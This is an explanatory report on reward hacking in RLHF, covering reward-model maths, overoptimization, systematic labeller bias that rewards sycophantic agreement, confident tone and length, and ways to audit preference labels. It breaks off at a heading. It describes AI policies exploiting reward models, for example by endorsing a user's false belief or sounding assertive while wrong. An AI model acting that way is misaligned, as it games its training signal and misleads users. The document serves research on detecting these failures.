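# Reward exploits that lie inside the training distribution

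## How a reward model is trained and two ways it can be wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers use the judgements to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The score is an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, which is what the developers actually want, usually some blend of correctness and real helpfulness. Training can therefore push the score up while the true reward stays flat or falls. The resulting text is sometimes visibly strange, but it can also look ordinary and score highly because the people who labelled the data liked answers of that kind.

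Suppose a user asks for a plan to build a new garden shed. The user says that lightning destroyed the old one and that the new one will go on the same spot because lightning never strikes twice. One answer agrees that the spot is now safe and gives a tidy plan. The other explains that lightning can and does hit the same place again, suggests some protection, and gives much the same plan. A labeller picks the answer that agrees, perhaps because it is friendlier or because the labeller also believes the saying. The only information the reward model gets from this pair is that the labeller preferred the agreeing answer.

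Sycophancy is endorsing a user's claim, view or work when it needs correction. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that people, and models trained on their preferences, chose convincingly written agreement over a correction a non-negligible fraction of the time. This does not show a general preference for flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded three preference datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins for agreement often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Cases like the shed are therefore a concern, but they are not typical.

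### From comparisons to a trained policy

A policy is a language model treated as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt, and the base policy is the model before preference training. For each prompt, a labeller marks the better of two answers, often both from the base policy, to produce a preference pair. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) compares four public datasets, which each hold between about 30,000 and 200,000 examples. Labellers often disagree, and the paper cites 73% agreement between them on general instruction-following tasks.

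To turn choices into scores, developers nearly always use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, an answer with a one-point lead wins 73% of the time, and one with a two-point lead wins 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Only score differences matter, so adding five points to every answer to a prompt changes nothing.

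The formula also gives the score gap from the labellers' preferences. If a share p of labellers prefers answer a, the best-fitting gap is log(p / (1 − p)). If 60 labellers in 100 pick the agreeing answer about the shed, a well-fitted reward model scores it 0.41 points above the correction. The loss does not distinguish labellers who prefer an answer because it is accurate from those who prefer it because it is comforting.

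Next comes the policy. Developers search for the policy π that maximizes

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ base policy)

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, charges the policy for leaving its starting point. KL divergence is the average, over the trained policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. It is zero when nothing has changed, and its unit is the nat. The number β is the optimization strength: a large β makes departure cheap and pushes hard towards high reward. (Some papers put β in front of the penalty, so that the same letter means the reverse.) Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start their analysis from the exact solution of this problem:

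π(answer) ∝ base policy(answer) × exp(β × r(answer))

It multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor that grows with the answer's score. Real training algorithms only approximate this target.

Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model, and it needs no policy training. The developer draws N answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The usual measure of how far this moves the output from the base policy is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.2 nats for N = 8 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Shapira and colleagues prove that best-of-N, too, only reweights the base policy's answers, with weights that depend on how each answer's score ranks among the others. Neither method can produce an answer that has zero probability under the base policy.

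Many developers now replace some or all of the human labellers with an AI judge. The formulas stay the same, but the reward inherits the judge's blind spots and linguistic biases, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. In their example, a cleaning robot's true reward is one point for each clean room, but the proxy counts only the attic. A robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic gains one point of proxy reward and loses one point of true reward. Over the full set of randomized policies, a proxy is unhackable only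 if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Almost every proxy is therefore hackable, so knowing that a reward model is hackable in this sense does little to predict how a particular training run will exploit it, if at all.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a base policy. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, which rules out proxies that were never sensible. Hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's level. This definition suits RLHF, where every run has a base policy. The rest of this report uses it, but also requires the comparison to name the set of prompts on which it is made. Without that requirement, a policy may get much better at writing code and worse at correcting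 false beliefs, and the decline will be hidden because its average true reward is still well above the base policy's.

### When the policy reaches answers the reward model never learned to score

According to the common explanation of reward hacking, the reward model is trained on a limited range of text, and optimization leads the policy to produce answers outside that range, where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

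The classic evidence comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels are expensive, so they let a large reward model of 6 billion parameters play the part of the human. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, optimized policies against the small models, and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gold score under best-of-N with

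gold score = d × (a − c × d)

where a and c are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = a/(2c), and past that point more optimization does harm. Having chosen the formula on data up to N = 1,000, they tested it at N = 60,000, about 10 nats from the base policy, and it held. With reinforcement learning in place of best-of-N, log d takes the place of the last d. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also describes methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

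Gao and colleagues first consider whether noise could make the curve turn down. If the score equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, then selecting for a high score partly selects for noise that happens to raise the score, and only a fraction Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)) of each point gained is a gain in true reward. That fraction is always positive, so this kind of noise makes selection less efficient but cannot make the true reward fall. They attribute the fall to answers outside the training distribution. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the reward model may go on rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

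This is now the standard account. Wang and colleagues describe strong optimization as pushing the policy into "low-density regions" of the output space, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the problem the alignment analogue of covariate shift. In covariate shift, the reward model has to score different answers from those it was trained on, but the right score for any given answer stays the same. This danger affects current reward models. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) got a reward model at the top of a public benchmark to score nonsense above good reference answers.

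Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of data to the picture. In their model the gain in true reward can never exceed

s × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where s is the spread of true reward across answers, K the KL budget, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Their advice is to let K grow in step with log(pM). Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify about 2.3 more nats of optimization. In experiments with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain followed the predicted curve closely.

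A policy can also go wrong while it is still close to its starting point. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, study answers that are rare in the preference data and so have only a handful of labels. Under Bradley-Terry, an answer one full point worse than its rival still wins 27% of comparisons. If it appears in only one comparison, it may well win, and training then raises its probability. They call this Type I reward hacking. In Type II, a good but rarely compared answer loses by bad luck, and training worsens a base policy that was right to favour it. They construct cases with only three possible answers in which common training methods fall short of the best policy by a fixed margin, with a probability of at least about 10%, however large the dataset. KL penalties do not prevent this.

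All these results assume that the labels are right, at least on average. In Gao and colleagues' design, which Aouad and colleagues also use, the gold model both produces the labels and scores the outcome, so the labels are right by construction. Rashidinejad and Tian draw their labels from the true reward, which makes them right on average. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch between the labels and what people intend is a further source of overoptimization, which their set-up does not capture.

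### When the answers are familiar and the labels are wrong

Both answers in the shed example are short, fluent and common, and the reward model may have been trained on thousands like them. It correctly predicts which answer the labellers chose, but the labellers were wrong.

Random labelling errors do very different damage from errors that lie in a consistent direction. If a labeller picks the wrong answer at random with probability q, an answer that should win a share p of its comparisons wins 0.5 + (1 − 2q)(p − 0.5) instead. With q = 0.3, 80% becomes 62%. The better answer's lead shrinks, but it stays ahead for any q below 0.5, and more labels make the order more certain. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets, and the resulting reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. The models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 without reversing.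 Aouad and colleagues found that their scaling law still held when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels. Human errors are probably less uniform than this. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) treats errors as more likely when two answers are close in quality, which also leaves the better answer ahead.

Systematic label error leans one way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out the arithmetic. Let a fraction f of labels come from people whose choices lean by δ towards some kind of answer. The recorded preference becomes p + fδ, and no amount of averaging removes the extra term. If 20% of the labels lean by 15 percentage points, an even contest turns into 53 to 47, and the reward model learns a gap of about 0.12 points. A hundred labels could not reliably tell 53% from 50%. A million labels fix the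 figure at 53% to within a tenth of a point or so, and the reward model ends up more certain of the wrong value. (Their own suspicion, that stress shifts what labellers prefer, is still a hypothesis, but the sum holds for a lean of any origin.)

*ABC-Align* (2026) simulates the same contrast. The true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features. One set of labels comes from the true weights plus noise that averages to zero, and the other comes from a "teacher" whose weights are skewed in a fixed wrong direction. With unlimited labels, training would recover the true weights from the first set but the teacher's weights from the second. Shapira and colleagues show this more generally, assuming infinite data and an unrestricted reward model. If labellers favour agreement on average, in the log-odds sense that Bradley-Terry uses, the ideal reward is also higher for agreement. Optimization can then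 amplify this bias, by an amount that a later calculation makes exact, but the bias originates in the labels.

| Error | What happens with the shed | What more labels of the same kind do |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The labels are right, but the trained policy starts to answer with 5,000-word treatises full of invented lightning statistics. No labeller ever compared such answers, and their scores are guesses. | Little, unless the new pairs include treatises |
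| Random label noise | Most labellers prefer the correction. Some click the wrong button, equally often in either direction. | Average the slips out, so that the correction scores higher |
| Systematic label error | Labellers believe the saying, or like the friendlier tone, and 60 in 100 choose the agreeing answer. | Confirm the 60%, so that agreement scores higher with more certainty |

The overall rate of wrong labels does not distinguish the last two rows. Suppose 3,000 of 100,000 pairs are labelled wrongly. If the errors are scattered at random, they weaken every preference slightly. If they all fall among the 5,000 pairs in which a user holds a false belief and the correction should have won, the labels on those pairs favour agreement by 60 to 40, and the reward model learns to score agreement above correction. In both cases, 97% of the labels are correct. A test on held-out pairs from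 the same labellers will not expose the problem, because those labels also favour agreement.

### Exploits inside the distribution

An in-distribution exploit is a gain in reward without a gain in true reward, made by answers of a kind already common in both the preference data and the base policy's output. Applying this definition strictly requires choosing the prompts, the features that sort answers into kinds, and a minimum share that counts as common, say 5%. The trained policy must then have a higher average reward than the base policy, but no higher average true reward. This gain must remain when counting only answers of kinds that reach the minimum share in both the preference pairs and the base policy's output for such prompts.

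Both parts of that last condition matter. In the three-answer case that illustrates Type I hacking, the base policy gives the bad answer a third of its probability, but the case still counts as sparse coverage because the preference data hardly contain that answer. The requirement on true reward is weaker than the one for reward hacking, so padding that makes answers longer but no better is an exploit even if it only wastes the reader's time.

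Wrong labels are the main source of such exploits, but not the only one. Gao and colleagues describe a case where length correlates with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. Even if every label is right, the reward model may still learn to reward length itself. A surface feature that predicts the label but isn't what the label is meant to measure is called a shortcut.

An in-distribution exploit need not make any single answer unusual. Suppose the base policy agrees with the user about the shed in 20% of its answers, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer above every correction. Best-of-8 sampling then selects an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the eight agrees, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8^8, or 83%. This shift corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 1.2 nats from the base policy, compared with the 10 nats that Gao and colleagues reached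 in their experiments. Yet each selected answer is an unaltered draw from the base policy, so a reader who saw one could not tell whether selection had taken place. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which an error that is rare under the base model may become common after optimization.

Reweighting can still produce atypical answers. Best-of-60,000 can return something the base policy writes only once in 60,000 attempts, which is why the definition requires a substantial share. Gao and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the KL figure. Some changes to a policy increase KL without changing either reward, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially with little KL.

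Whether an answer is typical depends on which features are measured. The answers about the shed that agree with the user resemble those that correct the user in length, vocabulary and grammar. The mix of answers therefore looks the same on those features before and after selection, and an out-of-distribution alarm that relies on them would miss the change. Yet the share of answers that endorse a false claim rises from 20% to 83%. Endorsement has to be judged against the prompt, since agreement is common and proper when the user is right. Measuring too many features also fails, because every paragraph becomes unique and nothing counts as typical. The same flaw can be typical or atypical depending on its degree, as when an answer of 200 words is padded to 300, a length labellers saw every day, or to 5,000, which is outside that range.

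## Finding out where human judges misread AI answers

Labellers work fast. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers 30 pence to score a pair of AI answers and 60 pence to check a pair for errors. Median earnings were more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than a minute and a half to score and less than three minutes to check. Few people can verify a page of facts in that time, so labellers use heuristics, rules of thumb that replace a hard question (is this true?) with an easy one (does it sound right?). Heuristics often give the right result, but they cause systematic label error when labellers give too much weight to how right an answer sounds, because the error always favours the same kind of answer.

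### Fluent answers and first impressions

People take ease of reading as a sign of truth. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed in 1999 that readers were slightly more likely to accept statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" when the print stood out clearly from the background. Language models write smoothly whether or not their facts are right, so ease of reading is nearly useless for judging whether their answers are true.

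*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which evaluators rated anonymized chatbots over three rounds. The evaluators had separate criteria, such as correctness, relevance and consistency, but tended to merge them into a single impression shaped by form and fluency. They relied more on surface cues as the tasks grew denser. Both the tasks and the rating form changed each round, so it is unclear which of the two caused this shift.

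Hosking and colleagues found the same effect in a cleaner test. They included some answers that the same model had written for a different request. Being off topic doesn't make an answer less true, and the instructions told annotators to judge facts regardless of the request. Annotators still marked these answers down for factual errors and self-contradiction. Their low opinion of the whole answer had affected their ratings of qualities it had no bearing on.

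### Confident answers hide their errors

People mistake confidence for competence in much the same way. In 2004 Paul Price and Eric Stone found that people preferred the more confident of two financial advisers and thought that adviser knew more. Hosking and colleagues studied the same question with AI answers, and the claim that people miss more mistakes in assertive answers comes from their experiment.

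The researchers generated 1,500 answers from five models to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They varied the style with a hidden system prompt, an instruction that the model reads before the user's request. They used four style instructions: sound cautious and uncertain, as if you did not know the topic; sound authoritative and persuasive; use simple language; or use complex language. The remaining answers had no style instruction. One group of annotators scored overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. For comparison, the researchers carefully checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves.

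| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, annotators | Factual errors, researchers | Misstatements of the request, annotators | Misstatements of the request, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

These figures leave out answers in which the model refused the request. As the tone grew more assertive, annotators reported fewer factual errors and the researchers found more. Annotators reported factual errors at 57% of the researchers' rate in cautious answers, 21% in ordinary ones and 9% in assertive ones. They also overlooked repetition in assertive answers, marking it in 1.2% of them, while the researchers marked it in 10.5%. Complex language did not have the same effect on factual judgements, since annotators reported factual errors at about the same rate in simple answers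 (5.1%) as in complex ones (4.4%).

The researchers' figures are less reliable than the annotators'. Their percentages match 6 wrong answers out of 48 for the cautious tone and 14 out of 57 for the assertive one, a difference that could be chance. They also knew the hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. Tone was not the only thing that changed, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. The annotators' figures are based on about 300 answers per instruction, minus refusals. There is therefore good evidence that annotators missed most factual errors in ordinary and assertive answers, and that they reported the fewest errors among answers that showed no sign of having fewer. It remains uncertain whether an assertive tone makes models err more often.

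Overall quality scores also correlated with assertiveness, at 0.68, and with complexity, at 0.53. Good answers may sound more assertive, so the correlation alone does not show that tone raised the scores. But the cautious instruction produced the lowest scores, and the assertive instruction produced slightly higher scores than no instruction.

An earlier round of the same study, with 900 answers, helps explain why. Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each of ten error types lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request had much smaller effects. Annotators also agreed with each other far more about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about facts (0.64). They can spot a refusal at a glance but have to look up a date to find out that it is wrong. Hosking and colleagues suspect that training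 on such scores makes models more assertive, but confirming this requires testing trained models.

Later work held the answer fixed and changed only how the model presented it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had three models explain their answers to quiz questions in versions that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". About 180 people then estimated the probability that each answer was correct. For all three models, each step up in stated certainty raised people's estimates.

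Steyvers and colleagues also measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones when the models explained themselves in their usual style. They used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. People scored 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, scored 0.75 to 0.78. People's estimates became more accurate in a simulation that used only explanations whose wording matched the model's internal probability. Trusting a confident tone is therefore reasonable, except when the tone carries no information about whether the answer is right.

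The effect extends to people's confidence in themselves. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), participants who saw a model's answer and its stated confidence improved their accuracy from 62% to 70%, but their average confidence rose twice as much, from 69% to 85%.

### Length, citations and agreement

The effort heuristic is the habit of judging work by the labour behind it. Justin Kruger and colleagues found in 2004 that people rated a poem higher if they believed the poet had spent longer on it. A long AI answer looks like more work, although generating it takes almost no effort.

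Steyvers and colleagues compared long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) with short ones (24 to 34 words) and with a bare statement of the answer and its certainty (about 9 words). People trusted the long explanations most and the bare statements least. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements). Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length until answers began to repeat themselves. Neither study asked people how much effort they thought an answer had taken, so both leave open whether people trust longer answers more because they seem to have taken more effort.

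Citations offer another shortcut, because counting them is much easier than opening them. In a 1984 experiment by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, people with little at stake were swayed more by the number of arguments than by their quality. *Search Arena* (2025) reports a similar pattern for chatbots that search the web. In a regression on users' choices between answers, citations that supported the claim had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

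Two other studies suggest that readers are not that easily fooled by citations. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports an experiment in which people trusted answers with one or five citations more than answers with none, but five citations raised trust no more than one did, and random citations lowered it. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) finds that human judges preferred more varied sources but fewer citations in total, and penalized answers whose citations did not match the reference list.

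The results are consistent with each other if readers notice obvious faults, such as a random link to a page on the wrong subject or a missing reference. The irrelevant citations in *Search Arena* were often on a related subject but did not support the claim, which readers can discover only by reading the source. A test of one's own labellers should therefore use citations of this kind.

The last cue is agreement with one's own view. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, and each side found the study that backed its own position more convincing. This bias is harder to identify in ratings of AI answers, because the labeller is often not the user whose opinion the answer endorses. A labeller who picks the agreeing answer about the shed may share the user's belief or merely like the friendlier tone. Preference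 data do not usually record what labellers believed, so they cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Errors planted on purpose

Hosking and colleagues had to find the errors before they could count how many of them annotators missed. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) planted the errors themselves. They had one model write two similar answers to each of 100 prompts that call for several sentences of facts. They then added one to three factual errors, such as a wrong name, number or date, to one answer in each pair without changing its style, and corrected any obvious errors in the other. In an answer about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, the planted errors are a count of nine storeys instead of eight and a suggestion that sabotage may have contributed to the lean.

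Three annotators then said which answer they preferred. When they chose one, they chose the more accurate answer 76.83% of the time. Of all their labels, about 63% favoured the more accurate answer, 19% favoured the one with planted errors, and 18% were ties. If annotators guessed whenever they had not noticed an error, and half of those guesses were right, they would have spotted the difference in only 54% of the pairs where they chose an answer.

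For a reward model trained on such labels, the best-fitting score gap at 76.83% still favours the accurate answer by 1.2 points. Findeis and colleagues kept the two answers similar in style, so labellers who missed an error mostly chose at random, which adds random noise to the labels. Missed errors do damage when labellers choose by some other cue instead, such as a more confident tone or two extra paragraphs, because this biases the labels in a consistent direction. A test of labellers therefore has to measure both how often they miss errors and which cues they rely on when they do.

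### Labels with no stable preference behind them

Some labels do not reflect a judgement. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, meaning that people without an opinion gave one because they were asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that preference data contain non-attitudes too. In one dataset, an annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

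They separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever catches their attention. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful requests were, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 such comparisons. The comparisons came from only three pairs of requests, and one researcher judged the wordings equivalent.

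Their most striking figure concerns the majority vote. For each annotator and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated

inconsistency = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the same annotator's ratings

A value near 1 means that the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. Annotators below the median on this measure rated requests 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than annotators above it did. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests.

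The measure can mistake careful judgment for inconsistency, because a theme contains both mild and severe requests, and an annotator who weighs each one carefully will also show a wide spread. The 18.6% measures how much a majority label depends on who votes, but not which majority is right. In a simulation that drew five annotators for each request, the verdict changed on 17 requests when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. The annotators were also rating single requests on a contested question, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They leave open whether filtering annotators improves a reward model.

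Labellers may not hold stable preferences, but they can be asked to explain their choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how far such explanations can be trusted, using a method from research on choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has swapped one's choice. In the original 2005 experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and then explained their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. They noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

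Wu had 50 people each compare 20 pairs of AI answers. After four of the choices, Wu used the next page to present the rejected answer as the one they had selected and asked them to justify it. Participants failed to object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer himself a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

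The 91% overstates how many people adopted the swapped answer as their own. Only 21% of the justifications drew on its content. Another 34.5% described the answer the person had originally chosen, which suggests that some memory of it remained, and 35.5% were too vague to classify ("Good response. I like it"). The page also showed only one answer, while many labelling tools keep both in view. The swap came after the choice, so the result does not show that the original label was wrong. It does undermine the practice of treating labellers' stated reasons as evidence of what drove their choices.

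### Testing one's own labellers

Because explanations are unreliable, finding out which cues drive labels requires changing the cues and seeing whether the labels change. The studies above provide most of what such a test needs.

1. **Plant known errors.** Take at least 100 pairs of similar answers to prompts typical of the task, and put a factual error into one answer of each pair. Keep a record of the change, and have someone with the relevant knowledge check the other answer.

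2. **Vary one surface feature at a time.** Make one version of each pair in which the correct answer has the feature, say a confident opening, and another in which the wrong answer has it. Show each labeller only one version, and randomize which answer appears first. Ask a separate group to rate the feature, because features tend to move together: Hosking and colleagues' annotators also rated simply worded answers as less assertive. To test agreement, change the opinion that the user expresses in the prompt and leave the answers alone. Ask labellers afterwards what they believe about the subject.

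3. **Keep the normal working conditions.** Use the usual pay and instructions, and do not mention planted errors. When Hosking and colleagues had annotators check for specific errors before giving an overall score, the errors weighed more heavily in that score. A warned labeller is a different instrument from the one that produced the data.

4. **Record time and confidence, and repeat some items.** Offer a "cannot tell" option. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

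The results can be converted into reward. Suppose labellers pick the correct answer 85% of the time when it has the confident opening, but only 60% of the time when the wrong answer has it. The log-odds are 1.73 and 0.41. Half their sum, 1.07, is the reward labellers give for being correct, and half their difference, 0.66, is the reward they give for sounding confident. Correctness earns more in this example, but it earns less when errors are harder to spot, and once its reward falls below 0.66 the confident wrong answer will score higher. It is therefore worth calculating the two numbers separately for easy and hard errors. Detecting a drop in accuracy from 80% to 70% takes about 300 judgements per version, and more if they come from only a few people.

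Labellers' speed and confidence help to explain their mistakes. If labellers who spend longer on a pair choose correctly more often than others do on the same pair, more time per item may help. If slow and fast labellers do equally badly, they probably lack the knowledge or a way to look things up. Wrong choices made with low confidence can go to a second judge, but confident mistakes are more dangerous because a filter on confidence lets them through.

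### Mistakes and differences of taste

A labeller who prefers a 300-word answer to a 150-word one because it has more examples has made no mistake, but one who prefers it because they believe longer answers are more likely to be true has. Evidence could overturn that belief, so researchers can test for it. After the main experiment, they can show labellers the planted error with a source and ask them to choose again. If labellers switch, the first label was a mistake, and if they understand the error but keep their choice, they are expressing a priority. Some people will switch merely because they were asked twice, so the test needs control pairs in which the new information is true but has no bearing on which answer is better.

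Annotators can also disagree because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each will give the same label when asked again and keep it when shown the facts, but averaging their labels mixes answers to three different questions. The way to fix this is to clarify the instructions, not to remove annotators.

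A sincere preference can still be the wrong label for the developers' purpose. A labeller who knows that lightning can strike twice may still prefer the friendlier answer about the shed. If the developers want false beliefs corrected, that label departs from the true reward as much as one based on the old saying. Teaching the labeller about lightning will not change this preference, so the instructions have to state whether correctness comes before tone.

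## Estimating how many preference labels are wrong

Planted errors show how labellers handle known kinds of mistakes, but an existing dataset contains real answers whose mistakes nobody has listed. Re-annotation is the direct way to estimate how many of its labels are wrong. Better-informed judges relabel a sample of the pairs, and the developers count how often the new labels contradict the old ones.

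### Drawing the sample and choosing the judges

The sample should be random within each topic, with extra pairs from topics where errors would matter most. In the earlier case of 100,000 pairs, all 3,000 wrong labels fall among the 5,000 pairs where a user holds a false belief. A plain random sample of 400 would contain about 20 of those 5,000 pairs. Perhaps 12 of the 20 would have wrong labels, which is compatible with any error rate from about 39% to 81% in this topic. If the developers instead draw 100 pairs from this topic and 300 from the rest, they can expect about 60 wrong labels among the 100, which narrows the range to between 50% and 70%. They can then get the overall rate by weighting each topic's rate by its share of the dataset, here 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 0% = 3%.

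In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Carr and colleagues (2025) audited HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of about 160,000 preference pairs covering helpfulness and harmlessness. They found quality problems that can make a trained model's safety behaviour differ between demographic groups.

The developers hide the original labels from the judges and shuffle the order of the answers. Judges who can see a label may try to justify it, as people did with the swapped choices in Wu's experiment. The judges also need to know the subject, have sources available, and spend far longer on each pair than Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did. At 15 minutes a pair, two judges who each review 400 pairs need 200 hours in total.

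Judges need four verdicts to choose from: one answer is better, the other is better, both are good, or both are bad. Without the last two, they have to pick a winner even when they see none, so some of their disagreements with the labels are random. Two judges work separately and write down their reasons, and a third settles the pairs on which they differ. Pairs with no better answer are counted separately. If 80 of 400 pairs have no better answer and the judges contradict the labels on 60 of the others, the error rate is 15% of all labels but 19% of the labels on pairs where one answer is better.

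### From a count to an error rate

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the experts find a better answer in all 400 pairs, that the sample matches the dataset's mix of topics, and that they contradict 60 labels. The observed rate is 60/400 = 15%, and its 95% interval is roughly

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400)

or 11.5% to 18.5%. Halving the width takes four times as many pairs.

Experts make mistakes too. If they err on a share a of pairs, independently of the labellers, they contradict a wrong label when they are right and a right label when they are wrong. With e for the true error rate of the labels,

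observed rate = e(1 − a) + (1 − e)a, so e = (observed rate − a) / (1 − 2a)

If the judges' error rate a is 5%, the estimate falls to (0.15 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.10), or about 11%, and the interval becomes 7% to 15%. With a = 10% the estimate falls to 6%, and with a = 15% it falls to zero, because the judges' own errors would account for every contradiction. The developers can estimate a by mixing some pairs with planted errors into the sample. The judges have to be more accurate than ordinary labellers. Findeis and colleagues' annotators picked the wrong answer in 23% of the pairs where they made a choice, and judges with that error rate would contradict 23% of labels even if every label were right.

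The formula fails when experts and labellers make the same mistakes. Let b be the share of pairs on which both are wrong. On those pairs the expert confirms the bad label, so the error never enters the count:

observed rate = e + a − 2b

With an observed rate of 15% and a = 5%, this gives e = 10% + 2b. If the two groups never err on the same pair, 10% of the labels are wrong. If every expert error falls on a label that is also wrong, 20% are. The same 60 contradictions are consistent with both figures. Planted errors do not show which figure is closer to the truth, because they may not trigger the beliefs or tastes that experts and labellers share. For example, an expert on garden buildings may well believe that lightning never strikes twice. Checking the labels against lightning records would help catch this shared error, but adding another expert with the same belief would not.

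The 60 contradicted labels can also show whether the errors lean towards one kind of answer. Suppose 45 of them favour the longer answer. If the shorter answer is better in half of all pairs, errors unrelated to length would favour the longer answer about 30 times, and a split at least as uneven as 45 to 15 would come up by chance about once in 7,000 samples. That baseline of 30 needs checking, because an error can favour the longer answer only when the shorter one is better. If experts prefer the longer answer in 60% of pairs, errors unrelated to length would favour it only about 24 times in 60.

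The labeling errors favor longer answers. The experts disagree with 45 of 200 labels (22.5%) where they prefer the shorter answer and with 15 of 200 (7.5%) where they prefer the longer one. After allowing for a 5% rate of independent expert error, about 19% of labels are wrong where the shorter answer is better and about 4% where the longer one is, compared with 11% overall.

### Human re-readings of HH-RLHF

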